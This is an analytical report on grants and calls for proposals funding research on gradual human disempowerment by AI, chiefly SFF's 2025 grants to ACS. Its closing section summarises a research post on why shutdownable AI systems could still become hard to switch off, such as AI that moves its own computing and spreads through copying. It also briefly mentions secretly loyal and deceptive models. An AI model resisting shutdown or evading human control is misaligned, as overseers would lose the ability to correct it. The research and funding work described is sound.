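The S-Process, in which evaluators take turns allocating money, produces very different grants from a vote. Suppose twelve evaluators have equal budgets. One values the next dollar for a small research group at 10 points, and the other eleven value it at zero. All twelve know of something else worth 5 points. A committee that averaged its members' scores would give the group less than 1 point and no money. Under the S-Process, the evaluator who values the group keeps funding it until another dollar there is worth less than 5 points.

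SFF deliberately favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and warns readers not to take its list of grants as the evaluators' average opinion. This is a sensible way to fund new ideas, since most people won't be convinced by them at first. But it means that a large grant may reflect the enthusiasm of one or two people, so the $706,000 isn't evidence that SFF's evaluators in general considered gradual disempowerment a priority.

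SFF's process includes a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages the real evaluators' numbers and recommends grants alongside them. It recommended no grant to ACS in 2025.

### Who recommended the money for ACS

Six of the twelve human evaluators sat on the Main Track panel, and three each sat on the Freedom and Fairness Track panels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) created the Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024 because it thinks that the political right and left have each come to champion one of these values, so a panel looking for consensus might neglect both. According to SFF's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026), people are free when they can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from "those holding the reins of power", and a society is fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life.

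The Freedom Track supplied $689,000 of ACS's $706,000, and the Main Track supplied the other $17,000. The evaluators may have seen gradual disempowerment as a threat to freedom, but it only partly fits SFF's definition, which assumes that somebody is in control. People could gradually lose influence without anyone else gaining control. The Fairness Track's stated aim, to "empower the disempowered", is worded more like the paper's title, but it refers to people who are already disadvantaged.

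The name of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track probably had little effect on which applications its evaluators funded. Applicants could flag their work as relevant to freedom or fairness, but evaluators on every track could fund any eligible application. Applications flagged for freedom received $11.82 million from all the evaluators combined. The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of that went to applications without the flag. The fund said that evaluators had crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the distinctions meant less that year.

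At least one of the three Freedom Track evaluators backed ACS. Two of them let SFF publish their names: Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Nell Watson, who works on AI ethics. The third remained anonymous. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has written about AI catastrophes that accumulate and was due to speak at the December workshop, was an evaluator on the Fairness Track, which recommended nothing for ACS.

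That zero doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of ACS. Once the Freedom evaluators had given it several hundred thousand dollars, other evaluators may have thought further money would do more good elsewhere. They may also have barely looked at the application, since SFF only required them to skim each one.

The size of the grant also depended on the Freedom Track's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but its three evaluators recommended grants totalling more than three times the upper figure. If they had kept to $4 million and cut every grant by the same proportion, ACS would have received about $197,000 from them. The cut might have been smaller, because evaluators fund their favourites first. Still, ACS benefited from Tallinn's willingness to let the evaluators distribute far more than planned, as well as from their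 opinion of its work.

The recommendation for ACS included a $306,000 matching pledge, and the other $400,000 didn't depend on other donors. Matching pledges were new in 2025, and applicants chose whether to accept them. The algorithm raised the scores of those who did, to reflect the outside money they would have to find. ACS may therefore have got a larger recommendation by accepting more risk.

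### Adding the groups nearby

Four other recipients have some connection with gradual disempowerment. Forethought and the Meaning Alignment Institute work on related topics. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that Turan ran, and the AI & Democracy Foundation have a broader focus, but including them shows how large the total could be if counted generously. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

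| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | 17 | 689 | 0 | 0 | 706 |
| Metaculus | 665 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | 0 | 0 | 195 | 0 | 195 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | 0 | 33 | 116 | 0 | 149 |
| Forethought | 66 | 6 | 17 | 14 | 103 |
| All five | 748 | 813 | 328 | 14 | 1,903 |

The five together account for 5.5% of the round. Including three other recipients would raise the share to almost 10%, but none of them mainly studies gradual disempowerment. PIBBSS, the fellowship programme that Ammann co-founded, was listed to receive $1,014,000, MATS, which hosted the scholar whom four of the paper's authors mentored, $289,000, and the Foresight Institute $175,000. The round also included $101,000 for the University of Toronto, where Duvenaud works, but that grant supports a group working on natural language processing.

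Each of the five groups got most of its money from a single track: ACS from the Freedom Track, Metaculus and Forethought from the Main Track, and the other two from the Fairness Track. Evaluators who had decided to fund gradual disempowerment as a subject would probably have given generously to several of these groups. The Freedom evaluators backed ACS heavily but gave Forethought $6,000 and the AI & Democracy Foundation nothing, so they seem to have been backing ACS in particular.

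The Survival and Flourishing Fund also simulated how its evaluators would have allocated another $15 million (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). Epistea would have received $190,000, probably meant for ACS. That is 1.3% of the extra money, compared with 2.1% of the actual round. Forethought would have received another $170,000, more than its total recommendation in the actual round. The evaluators apparently thought ACS was already fairly close to having as much money as it could use well. This fits Duvenaud's complaint that the subject isn't "shovel-ready", though a small team can also run out of uses for money because hiring takes time.

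### Why neither total measures money for gradual disempowerment

All of these grants are general support, so counting them in full can overstate the funding for work on gradual disempowerment. For example, if one of Forethought's nine researchers spent three months of 2025 on the topic, that was under 3% of the team's research time, and a proportional share of Forethought's $103,000 would be about $3,000. The right share of Metaculus's $750,000 is probably small too. Adding the full amount to ACS's figure would more than double it, mostly with money for forecasts about other topics.

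Better accounts wouldn't entirely solve this, because money from different donors is interchangeable. Suppose ACS has $400,000 from SFF and $400,000 from another donor, and spends half the total on gradual disempowerment and half on the psychology of language models. Its bookkeeper could assign SFF's money to either half without changing anybody's work. To learn what SFF's money achieved, a donor would have to ask what ACS would have dropped without it. ACS might have kept the disempowerment work and delayed some experiments on language models, or the other way round.

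The reason for a grant can also differ from its use. An evaluator might have backed ACS because *Gradual Disempowerment* impressed them and they expected its authors to write other good papers, and ACS might then have spent the money on a different subject. Or the evaluator could have cared only about the experiments on language models, while ACS spent the grant on a gradual disempowerment fellow. SFF keeps applications private unless applicants agree to share them, so outsiders can't check what ACS proposed.

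Applications closed on 2 May 2025, about three months after the paper came out, and SFF planned to announce its decisions by the end of September. It usually pays three weeks to three months after an announcement. ACS received $30,000 early through a speculation grant, but most of the rest is very unlikely to have arrived before the last quarter of the year. That money would mainly have paid for work in 2026, including the posts ACS was advertising in October.

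The paper and the two workshops of 2025 must therefore have relied on earlier money. The $64,000 that SFF recommended for ACS in its 2024 round can't have covered much of the cost, because it is less than the lowest annual salary in ACS's later job advert. Other donors or the university presumably paid most of the group's costs while it was establishing gradual disempowerment as a subject.

### ACS before and after the paper

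The 2025 recommendation was eleven times as large as the one in 2024, and the paper appeared between the two rounds. The increase looks less remarkable when compared with SFF's older lists, so the paper may not account for all of it.

| Round | Recommended for ACS | Total recommended or distributed | ACS's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $425,000 | $8.06 million | 5.3% |
| Second half of 2022 | Not listed | $10 million | None |
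| First half of 2023 | Not listed | $21 million | None |
| Second half of 2023 | $243,500 | $18.78 million | 1.3% |
| 2024 | $64,000 | $19.01 million | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $706,000 | $34.33 million | 2.1% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $425,000 for ACS in the group's first year, nearly three years before the paper. That is slightly more than the $400,000 recommended without a matching condition in 2025, even before adjusting for inflation. It was also a much larger share of its round, which was smaller than the 2025 round, based on the totals in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

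ACS doesn't appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) or *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). It may not have applied so soon after a large grant. In the second half of 2023, SFF recommended only $12,000 for ACS, but another $231,500 came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with a similar pool of applicants and Tallinn as its largest funder. Lightspeed decided first, and SFF took its decisions into account to avoid giving anyone too much. SFF's column alone therefore greatly understates Tallinn's support for ACS that year. The same list has $27,000 for an "Acs Base Rate Forecast", which is probably the project of someone named Acs, since many small Lightspeed grants appear under the applicant's surname.

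These recommendations totaled $732,500 across 2022, 2023 and 2024, or about $244,000 a year. The 2025 recommendation was 2.9 times that average with the full matching pledge and 1.6 times without it. Both are fairer measures of the change than the multiple of eleven over 2024, because that year's recommendation was by far the smallest of the years in which ACS appeared.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) allows a useful comparison, because Mowshowitz and Watson were on the Freedom Track in both years. In 2024, the track recommended $12,000 for ACS, or 0.4% of its money. In 2025, it recommended $689,000, or 4.9%. The amount grew 57-fold because the track's total grew about 4.3-fold and ACS's share of it grew about 13.5-fold.

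The second factor is the better evidence that a panel member had changed their mind about ACS. In 2024, $52,000 of the $64,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which suggests that several evaluators mildly approved of ACS. By 2025, a few evaluators strongly supported it.

The paper is an obvious explanation, but there are others. ACS may have asked for more money. The new matching pledges helped applicants who accepted them. The third Freedom evaluator may have been a different person in 2025.

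Other groups had similar funding increases without publishing anything on gradual disempowerment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, went from $54,000 to $1,607,000, and its share of the Freedom Track's money rose about sevenfold. The AI Policy Institute went from $142,000 to $1,635,000. SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus, went from $128,000 to $1,500,000. Funding for all three grew at least as much as ACS's in relative terms. The paper probably helped ACS, but a group that received little in 2024 could receive far more in 2025 for other reasons.

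Deger Turan, one of the paper's authors, was an evaluator for SFF's 2024 Main Track, just before the paper came out. That track recommended no funding for ACS. He may have had to stay out of the decision, since he was writing a paper with ACS's leader at about that time.

Funding for related groups doesn't show a clear increase either. SFF recommended $145,000 for the Meaning Alignment Institute in 2024 and $149,000 in 2025, while the round as a whole grew by 81%. The AI Objectives Institute, which Collins credits with a stream of work on gradual disempowerment, had $538,000 in 2024 and isn't on the 2025 list. Together with ACS, these groups' share of SFF's recommendations fell from 3.9% to 2.5%. If Metaculus, Forethought and the AI & Democracy Foundation are included, the share instead rises from 3.9% to 5.5%, since none of the three were on the 2024 list. The direction of the trend depends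 on which groups are counted, which is a good reason not to rely on either version.

### The rounds of 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) again increased its giving when it finalised its recommendations for the 2026 Main Round. It expected to distribute $63.64 million, up from $34.92 million in the 2025 round. It had announced a combined budget of $14 million to $28 million for the three tracks. SFF had also exceeded its estimates in 2024 and 2025.

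We can't infer ACS's grant from the new total. ACS's share in the rounds where it appeared has ranged from 0.3% to 5.3%, which would mean about $0.2 million to $3.4 million in 2026. Past grants don't guarantee new ones, because groups have to apply again each time and the evaluators change.

SFF doesn't fund individuals directly, so an independent historian or economist would first need an agreement with a fiscal sponsor. Universities can submit several applications if each comes from a distinct lab or project with its own plan. A speculation grant guarantees that the evaluators will consider an application, and more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one. The process takes six to eight months. These terms suit an existing group like ACS much better than the outsiders Duvenaud hoped to attract, who would have to find a sponsor or a lab before knowing whether their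 project was fundable.

SFF also ran three smaller rounds with separate evaluators, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. In announcing the third, SFF warned that AI "could entirely replace the human species" if humanity isn't careful. It argued that people could keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically, by enhancing themselves, especially their intelligence. SFF estimated that it would distribute $2 million to $4 million, took applications until 8 July 2026 and planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

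The worry behind the theme round is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, who also expect people to lose out because AI does their work better. But the round was meant to help people stay competitive, while Kulveit and colleagues want institutions that serve people even when they no longer are.

That looks difficult. A child born in 2027 with greatly enhanced intelligence would reach working age in the mid-2040s, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. Enhancements for adults might arrive sooner, but they would have to improve as fast as AI does and stay cheap enough for employers to prefer enhanced people. Even if this worked, people without the enhancements could lose their influence to people with them. Enhanced people might be better at designing institutions that protect everyone, but enhancement would then be a way of finding a solution later.

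A grant from this round for a brain implant, for example, therefore shouldn't count as funding for research on gradual disempowerment just because the announcement uses the word "empowerment". SFF also invited philosophical research on how people should use such technologies, and a project of that kind could count as direct funding if it dealt with the loss of human influence over society. Including the whole theme round would seriously overstate the funding, since its planned budget is about three to six times what SFF recommended for ACS in 2025.

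### Grants outside SFF's lists

SFF's lists mostly cover one donor's money, and work on gradual disempowerment can also get funding elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that supports many individuals and small projects, can pay for a few months of one person's research, and much of the work outside ACS is that size. Manifund's donors can do the same. One Manifund grant, $85,000 for a film about gradual disempowerment, names the subject in its description, which none of the grant purposes in SFF's 2025 list does.

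Some of this money also came from Tallinn. SFF and Lightspeed together recommended about $762,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund in the second half of 2023, and SFF recommended $90,000 for Manifund in 2024. If either recipient spent part of that money on a gradual disempowerment project, adding its grant to SFF's would count the same dollars twice.

New platforms will make the overlap harder to trace. One of them, Lightcone Commons, is run by the team behind LessWrong and Lighthaven and lets several funders use the same evaluators and split the cost of a project. It had chosen its first round of grants by late 2026.

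Any funding total depends most on Coefficient Giving, which gave $409 million in 2025. Everything SFF recommended for ACS that year, including the matching pledge, equals 0.17% of that amount, so a single medium-sized Coefficient grant could exceed it.

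## Calls for proposals

No funder appears to have issued a call for proposals that named gradual disempowerment in 2025 or 2026. A small or private call may have been missed, but the large public ones covered concentrated power, systems of many AI agents, or catastrophic risk in general. Researchers could still have obtained funding for work on gradual disempowerment through several of these calls, usually by changing what they proposed to study.

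### Power concentration

The call closest to gradual disempowerment was Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026. It lists twelve areas, including mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI models with secret loyalties. Typical grants were to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. Longview gave no overall budget, so the call can't be counted in a spending total until Longview names recipients.

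Longview's political economy area includes the possibility that governments could come to live on income from AI and become "fiscally disconnected" from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same mechanism in their tax example, so a project on it would count as direct work. Longview also points out that people who wanted to seize power have always needed soldiers, judges and officials to cooperate, and that automation would remove this check. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about clerks and police.

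Longview is worried about a small group gaining control over everyone else, but gradual disempowerment can happen without such a group. Longview wanted proposals to focus tightly on concentration of power rather than neighbouring problems. A study of how tax revenue from AI weakens voters would probably have qualified, since despotism is one likely result. A study of how AI-generated culture drifts away from human tastes probably wouldn't have, unless the applicant could identify who was directing the change.

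Longview's call came too late to influence anyone in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had issued an earlier call, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which offered up to $4 million. Its last review round was on 31 October 2024, three months before the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, so it was not a response to the paper. FLI warned that AI could "render most people economically irrelevant and politically impotent", and it invited work on human agency in a world where labour has no value. It also mentioned a future with no human in charge, but as the result of a rapid takeover by superintelligent AI. On economic and political irrelevance, the call is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than most of what funders wrote after the paper came out.

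The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made 13 awards. It had expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000, and if it spent the full $4 million, the average was about $308,000. One award pays for an index of how AI enables power concentration in all types of government, including mature democracies. Another went to Formation Research, which planned to forecast how likely power structures are to become permanently fixed. Others support investigative journalism and research on antitrust law. The index and the forecasts are adjacent to gradual disempowerment, but they are not new funding for 2025, because FLI had asked for this work in the summer of 2024.

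FLI's later calls were less closely related to gradual disempowerment. One was for engaging the public and other groups on AI safety, with full proposals due on 17 March 2025, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Another, listed in Technion's *Religious projects (including research) tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race* (2026), was for religious initiatives, most of them expected to cost $100,000 to $150,000. Both programmes are broad, though a theologian could have used the second to write about human influence after AGI.

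### Systems of many agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI agents and people, asked for two-page pre-proposals by 18 January 2025, before *Gradual Disempowerment* was published. The foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) sets a minimum grant of £10,000 and no maximum. Its earlier grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median close to £150,000. Early-career researchers could ask for up to £100,000 for a year.

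The foundation wanted to fund research on problems that involve several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI, and it preferred cases where the parties have different goals. Some of the research in this area would not have fit well. The lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues has many users and a chatbot, but they all want to know the true depth of a lake. Patell's model of two competing states has a conflict of interest but no AI agents, and the foundation was wary of theory with very restrictive assumptions. To fit the call better, Patell could have added AI advisers that bargain for each state, and Qiu and colleagues could have given the users different goals.

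In July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) published five grants totaling about $570,000. Two had begun in 2024, one on AI agents that join new teams and the other on humanitarian negotiations. The other three covered AI systems that acquire goals such as spite, AI's capacity for coercion, and the risks that interacting agents pose to international security. None was about people losing influence over society, though the foundation had not yet published four more grants from 2025.

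The foundation's next call was much larger. On 11 June 2026, it announced a fund of up to $10 million with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann's employer. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers one- or two-year grants in two tiers, one up to $300,000 and the other from $300,000 to $1 million. It gives the deadline as 8 August, but the announcement, Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, gives 9 August. The partners planned to choose recipients in the autumn.

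The funders wanted technical research in four areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and methods of oversight. Historical research, such as work on the welfare state, had no obvious place among them. The test environments could include virtual marketplaces, which would suit an experiment on the third claim of Kulveit and colleagues. A team could fill a marketplace with AI buyers and sellers, reduce the share of human customers from 90% to 10%, and measure how closely the goods on sale still followed human demand.

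The partners name three papers as the call's inspiration: one from Google DeepMind on AGI that emerges from networks of less capable agents, one from ARIA on secure agreements between agents, and the foundation's own report on multi-agent risks. They also cite 13 earlier works "among many others", including one that Krueger co-wrote in 2020. *Gradual Disempowerment* is not among the works they cite, which suggests that the call had other origins. *ARIA Scaling Trust* describes ARIA's own related call, which funds tools that let AI agents negotiate and check one another's actions, as part of an initiative of nearly £50 million.

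The Foresight Institute also funds this kind of research through its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security, which covers AI that prevents collusion and manipulation, agents that negotiate deals in everyone's interest, and tools that help groups coordinate. Grants typically run from $10,000 to over $300,000. Foresight puts its total at $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, but *Foresight Institute AI Safety RFPs* lists about $5 million across four categories, so multi-agent security presumably gets only part of it. Foresight later said it was shifting the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

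Foresight preferred prototypes to pure theory and wanted designs that prevent an "unhealthy concentration of influence". An AI delegate that helps tenants negotiate with a city's housing system would have been eligible, but an essay on the declining value of labour probably wouldn't. An earlier Foresight grant funded agents with "reduced disempowerment behaviors", which seems to refer to how one agent treats others, a much narrower matter than the future of human institutions. The agents were based on active inference, the theory that Kulveit had hoped to use for hierarchical agency. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) already listed both multi-agent scenarios and active inference in January 2025, so Foresight's interest in them didn't depend on the paper.

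### Which decisions should people keep?

A later call from Foresight Institute, the *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* (deadline 31 October 2026), is closer to gradual disempowerment. Its "Human Empowerment" area is about when people should keep control and when they should delegate to AI. Foresight suggests that control is worth keeping if it improves the outcome, if people have a right to it even when keeping it has drawbacks, or if giving it up is irreversible. In other cases, insisting on control may waste the benefits of AI or create "oversight theatre" that leaves nobody in charge.

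This approach is sensible for a single decision, but it could miss the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose a benefits office lets AI handle routine claims, then appeals, then the drafting of new rules. Each step might save money and be easy to reverse at the time. After ten years, the office may employ nobody who could do the work, and reversing the last step would mean rebuilding the whole staff. A project on how reversible decisions add up to an irreversible one would fit the call well and count as direct work.

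Foresight typically gives $30,000 to $100,000 per grant under this call, with smaller amounts for Human Empowerment than for most other areas. It requires grantees to make their work open source and strongly prefers people who will regularly work in person at its shared research spaces, the Nodes. Reviews take about three months, so decisions would come in early 2027. This call probably requires the least from somebody who already works on gradual disempowerment, but a grant would pay for well under a year of most researchers' time.

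### Catastrophic risk and alignment

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026. It covered six areas: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis and threat modelling. Gradual disempowerment fit best in the last area, where a researcher could study how a slow loss of influence would unfold and what the early signs would be. New recipients usually start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

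An applicant would have had to argue that the loss could be catastrophic. Coefficient said it wasn't looking for projects that merely improve how society adopts AI. Kulveit and colleagues make the required argument in their sixth claim, but a proposal to study one early step, such as how ministries use AI advice, would have had to explain convincingly how that step leads to catastrophe. Coefficient also preferred applicants who work with an established research institution and have a record of good research, which could have been a problem for an economist new to the subject.

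An earlier version of the call, from when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, has a footnote on extreme risks that includes "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI". This describes AI systems that pursue aims of their own, so the footnote isn't evidence of a new priority, even though the wording looks like a reference to the paper.

Coefficient Giving said it had already funded some applications. It closed the call to give its staff more time to look for neglected projects themselves, so if it becomes interested in gradual disempowerment, it might fund work on it without issuing a call. In February 2026 it also stopped taking applications for its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, and then began to wind down the fund behind it. A forecasting project like Turan's index might have been a candidate for that money.

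The technical calls left less room for research on gradual disempowerment. *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) divides Open Philanthropy's $40 million call from early 2025 into 21 areas. One of them, "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", might have covered a careful analysis of the six claims. Others, such as monitoring a model's internal activity, have little to do with the subject. *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders, lists two further calls from Schmidt Sciences with deadlines in May 2026. One offered up to $5 million for technical research on the risks of frontier AI, and the other offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect deceptive behaviour in language models.

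The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awards up to £1 million per project, and awards in its first round averaged roughly £450,000. *The Alignment Project*, the government's listing, describes the aim as AI systems that "remain under human control at every step". This goal differs from keeping people influential, because a company could fully control an AI system and still use it to replace its whole staff. But *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* welcomes projects outside its listed problems if they address the same questions. ACS's theory of agents made of other agents might have had a chance of funding, because it is mathematical and concerns how goals pass from one level to another.

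The UK AI Security Institute also runs a Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for academics and nonprofits whose work matches its remit. British guidance on systemic AI safety had a wider scope even before the paper. In October 2024, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* told applicants to expect more AI in every sector of the economy, models that act for their users, and more interaction between models. Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble under these conditions.

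### Humanity AI and the language of agency

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, run Humanity AI, which plans to give $500 million over five years. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (May 2026) reported $8 million in first grants and another $10 million for an open call. The grants included $500,000 to the AI Now Institute for research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center to train journalists, and $3 million for AI Civics, a programme that brings communities together in libraries to discuss how AI should be used.

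Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) followed on 10 September, with a deadline of 21 October. It offers $75,000 to $1 million for work in education, labour and the economy, or the arts and humanities. Humanity AI wants projects that "center human agency in decision-making about AI", and its press release (Humanity AI, 2026) described people demanding more agency and voice. Someone searching grant databases for "human agency" would find this call well before anything by Kulveit.

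The foundations come from a tradition of civil rights, labour organising and public-interest journalism. They focus on who decides how AI is used today, such as whether a warehouse may use it to watch its workers. They don't assume that AGI is coming or that people might permanently lose control of the economy, but their grantees could still help with gradual disempowerment. If a union wins a rule that AI must assist workers rather than replace them, employers keep needing people, which is one of the two sources of influence in the paper's argument. The union would want this rule even if it weren't concerned about disempowerment, so this is broad work.

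This classification matters because Humanity AI's $500 million programme comes to $100 million a year. Counting just 1% of the annual amount as funding for gradual disempowerment research would add $1 million, more than everything SFF recommended for ACS in 2025. Two other calls could also distort the total. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can stay relevant, which is more about the influence of states than of people. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10 million to $30 million call from Coefficient on health and wellbeing, mainly in poorer countries.

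### Testing one project against the calls

A hypothetical project helps to compare the terms. Suppose a political scientist and a programmer want $250,000 to spend a year building an index of human influence over government. They would study how five ministries decide things like disability claims and planning permits, and measure:

- how many decisions an AI system drafts
- how often officials change the drafts, and whether they can explain why
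- how quickly decisions change after voters or ministers ask for something different

The second and third measures are needed because, as with Turan's index, the share of decisions that AI drafts doesn't reveal who controls them.

| Call | Does $250,000 fit? | Main change the applicants would have to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 | Yes | Study ministries whose AI agents have conflicting aims |
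| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | Yes, in the lower tier | Simulate the ministries with AI agents from several owners |
| Foresight Institute, multi-agent security | Yes | Build a working tool and test it with several agents |
| Foresight Institute, Human Empowerment | No | Study one ministry, and publish the code and data |
| Longview Philanthropy | Yes | Measure who gains the influence that voters lose |
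| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Yes | Concentrate on how rulers use AI to gain power |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Yes | Explain how a falling score could end in catastrophe |
| Humanity AI | Yes | Work in the US, let caseworkers lead, and add a campaign |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Yes | Test the AI systems instead of the ministries |

Only Foresight's Human Empowerment area offers too little money for the full project, and applicants could keep almost the same subject there. They could study disability claims in a single ministry for a few months and add a comparison that Foresight specifically wants, showing where human review improves decisions and where it only slows them down.

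Longview would have been the best prospect for the full budget. Its area on monitoring includes how governments actually use AI in critical functions, which is most of what the index measures. The applicants would mainly have had to add a measure of who benefits, which could change the results. Suppose officials in two ministries stop reading AI-written drafts, and in one of them the minister's friends quietly choose the AI's instructions. Both ministries would score badly on the original index. An index of power concentration would flag the ministry where the friends choose the instructions, but might rate the other as safe because nobody there has gained power.

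FLI's call has a similar problem, and FLI also chose to fund another index of AI and government power. The pair would have competed with that team, or perhaps could have joined it and added the measure of how often officials change drafts.

The two calls from the Cooperative AI Foundation would have moved the project further from its purpose. For the 2026 call, the programmer could build a simulated ministry in which one AI agent represents the finance department, another a contractor and a third the minister, then change the minister's instructions and see whether the budget follows. The experiment would be easy to repeat, and it might show that agents that each follow instructions can still ignore the minister as a group. But it wouldn't measure how much influence voters have over a real ministry, and the political scientist would have little to do.

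Humanity AI excludes projects that are only research. The applicants could ask a union of benefits caseworkers to lead the project, decide what to measure, and use the results to negotiate a limit on automated decisions. The applicants would also need an American charity as the lead organisation or fiscal sponsor. This version might help the people in the ministry more than the original, but caseworkers have an interest in showing that human review is valuable, so the index would need an independent check.

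Applying to several calls needn't take long. Longview asked for a 300-word project description, and Coefficient suggested spending no more than an hour on the first form, while FLI allowed up to eight pages. An applicant could write three versions in a week and pursue whichever got a reply. If Longview funded the index, it would probably record the grant as research on power concentration, so a search of grant titles for "gradual disempowerment" would miss the full $250,000.

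## Fellowships and other ways into the field

Most of the calls for proposals suited people with a research record or institutional backing. Newcomers with neither could apply for a fellowship, which comes with a mentor and often a stipend, or pick a question and start alone. In early 2025 there was hardly anything to apply for. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), a part-time online programme, closed its spring applications on 8 January, about three weeks before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. AI Safety Camp, which forms online teams around chosen projects, had closed its applications in November 2024.

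### Douglas's list and the seven plans

In May 2025, Raymond Douglas posted a list of research projects that people could work on without applying to a program. The list is mostly open questions, which vary a lot in difficulty.

One project concerns property rights. Some people who doubt the argument for gradual disempowerment think humans will keep their influence because they own things, and many existing models assume secure ownership. Douglas expects that ownership won't stay secure by default, and wants someone to treat it as something that can weaken. A student could start with a pensioner who owns shares in an automated company. The shares pay her an income only while courts recognise her claim and someone enforces their rulings, so the student would ask who enforces them and what they gain from it. Even a rough answer would be useful, because Duvenaud's "best plan" after the July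 workshop relied on property rights holding.

Another project is to work out how much of the problem would remain if a single world government could regulate competition. Douglas thinks some readers missed part of the paper's argument when they took it to be mainly about competition, a problem that a strong enough treaty might solve. Some technologies, such as certain drugs, make people act against their own interests without giving anybody a competitive advantage. A world government would also have internal politics, with officials who flatter their superiors or buy votes, and AI could make them better at it.

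Forecasting gradual disempowerment together with the other dangers of AI is much harder, because a remedy for one danger may worsen another. For example, Douglas guesses that putting advanced AI development into one nationalised laboratory would reduce racing and so make misaligned AI less likely. But it might also make a coup easier and leave citizens with less power over the state.

Douglas promised at least one round of comments to the first ten people who sent him a plan of less than a page. He later edited the post to say he had received seven.

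Seven plans is a small number for an offer of free advice from one of the paper's lead authors, which suggests limited demand. But the edit has no date, so the plans could have taken a week or a year to arrive, and more may have come after he stopped counting. He also welcomed plans on other subjects, so some of the seven may have had little to do with the list. But the count excludes anyone who worked on a question from the list without telling him.

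The number is decent evidence that a few people cared enough to write a page for no money, but it is very little evidence of how much research followed. If all seven had then each spent the 10 to 20 hours that Douglas thought enough for useful progress, the total would be two to four weeks of one person's work.

### Why wouldn't people just switch the AI off?

The clearest direct fellowship project of 2025 was a MATS project that four of the paper's authors mentored. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) addresses a gap in the argument. If people lose most of their influence to AI systems that all still shut down without resisting when told to, people could switch them off and take their influence back, so the argument needs to explain why the loss would be permanent.

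GideonF offers eight answers. In some, the people who hold the off switch may decide to give it up because they think it wrong to be able to turn off a being with moral status, have grown fond of it, or fear that somebody will trick them into turning it off at the wrong moment. In others, laws give AI systems rights, or the economy relies so heavily on AI that a shutdown would itself be a catastrophe.

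An AI system that schedules freight and is indifferent to shutdown might move its own computing between data centres to save on electricity. This would make it slightly harder to shut down than its rivals, so it would keep running a little more often and more companies would copy it. After many rounds of copying, most systems could be hard to switch off, although nobody wanted that.

Competition is a more familiar obstacle. Suppose AI runs two freight companies, and each company's board could shut the AI down and bring back human managers. If both boards do this, both regain control and neither loses ground, but if only one does, the other company takes its customers. GideonF compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating.

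The comparison may be too pessimistic. A board can shut its AI down for a month and restart it, so the game looks repeated at first, which gives rivals more reason to cooperate. It becomes one-shot only if a company can't recover from falling behind for a month. That seems likely in only some industries, and someone could study which ones.

A commenter on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* objected that people don't have this kind of control even now, since a majority of voters in a democracy can't reliably get a particular company to switch off a data centre. That's true, but they can elect a government that changes the law, and several of the pathways would remove that slower option too. The objection makes it harder to say how much people stand to lose, which is also the difficulty in building an index.

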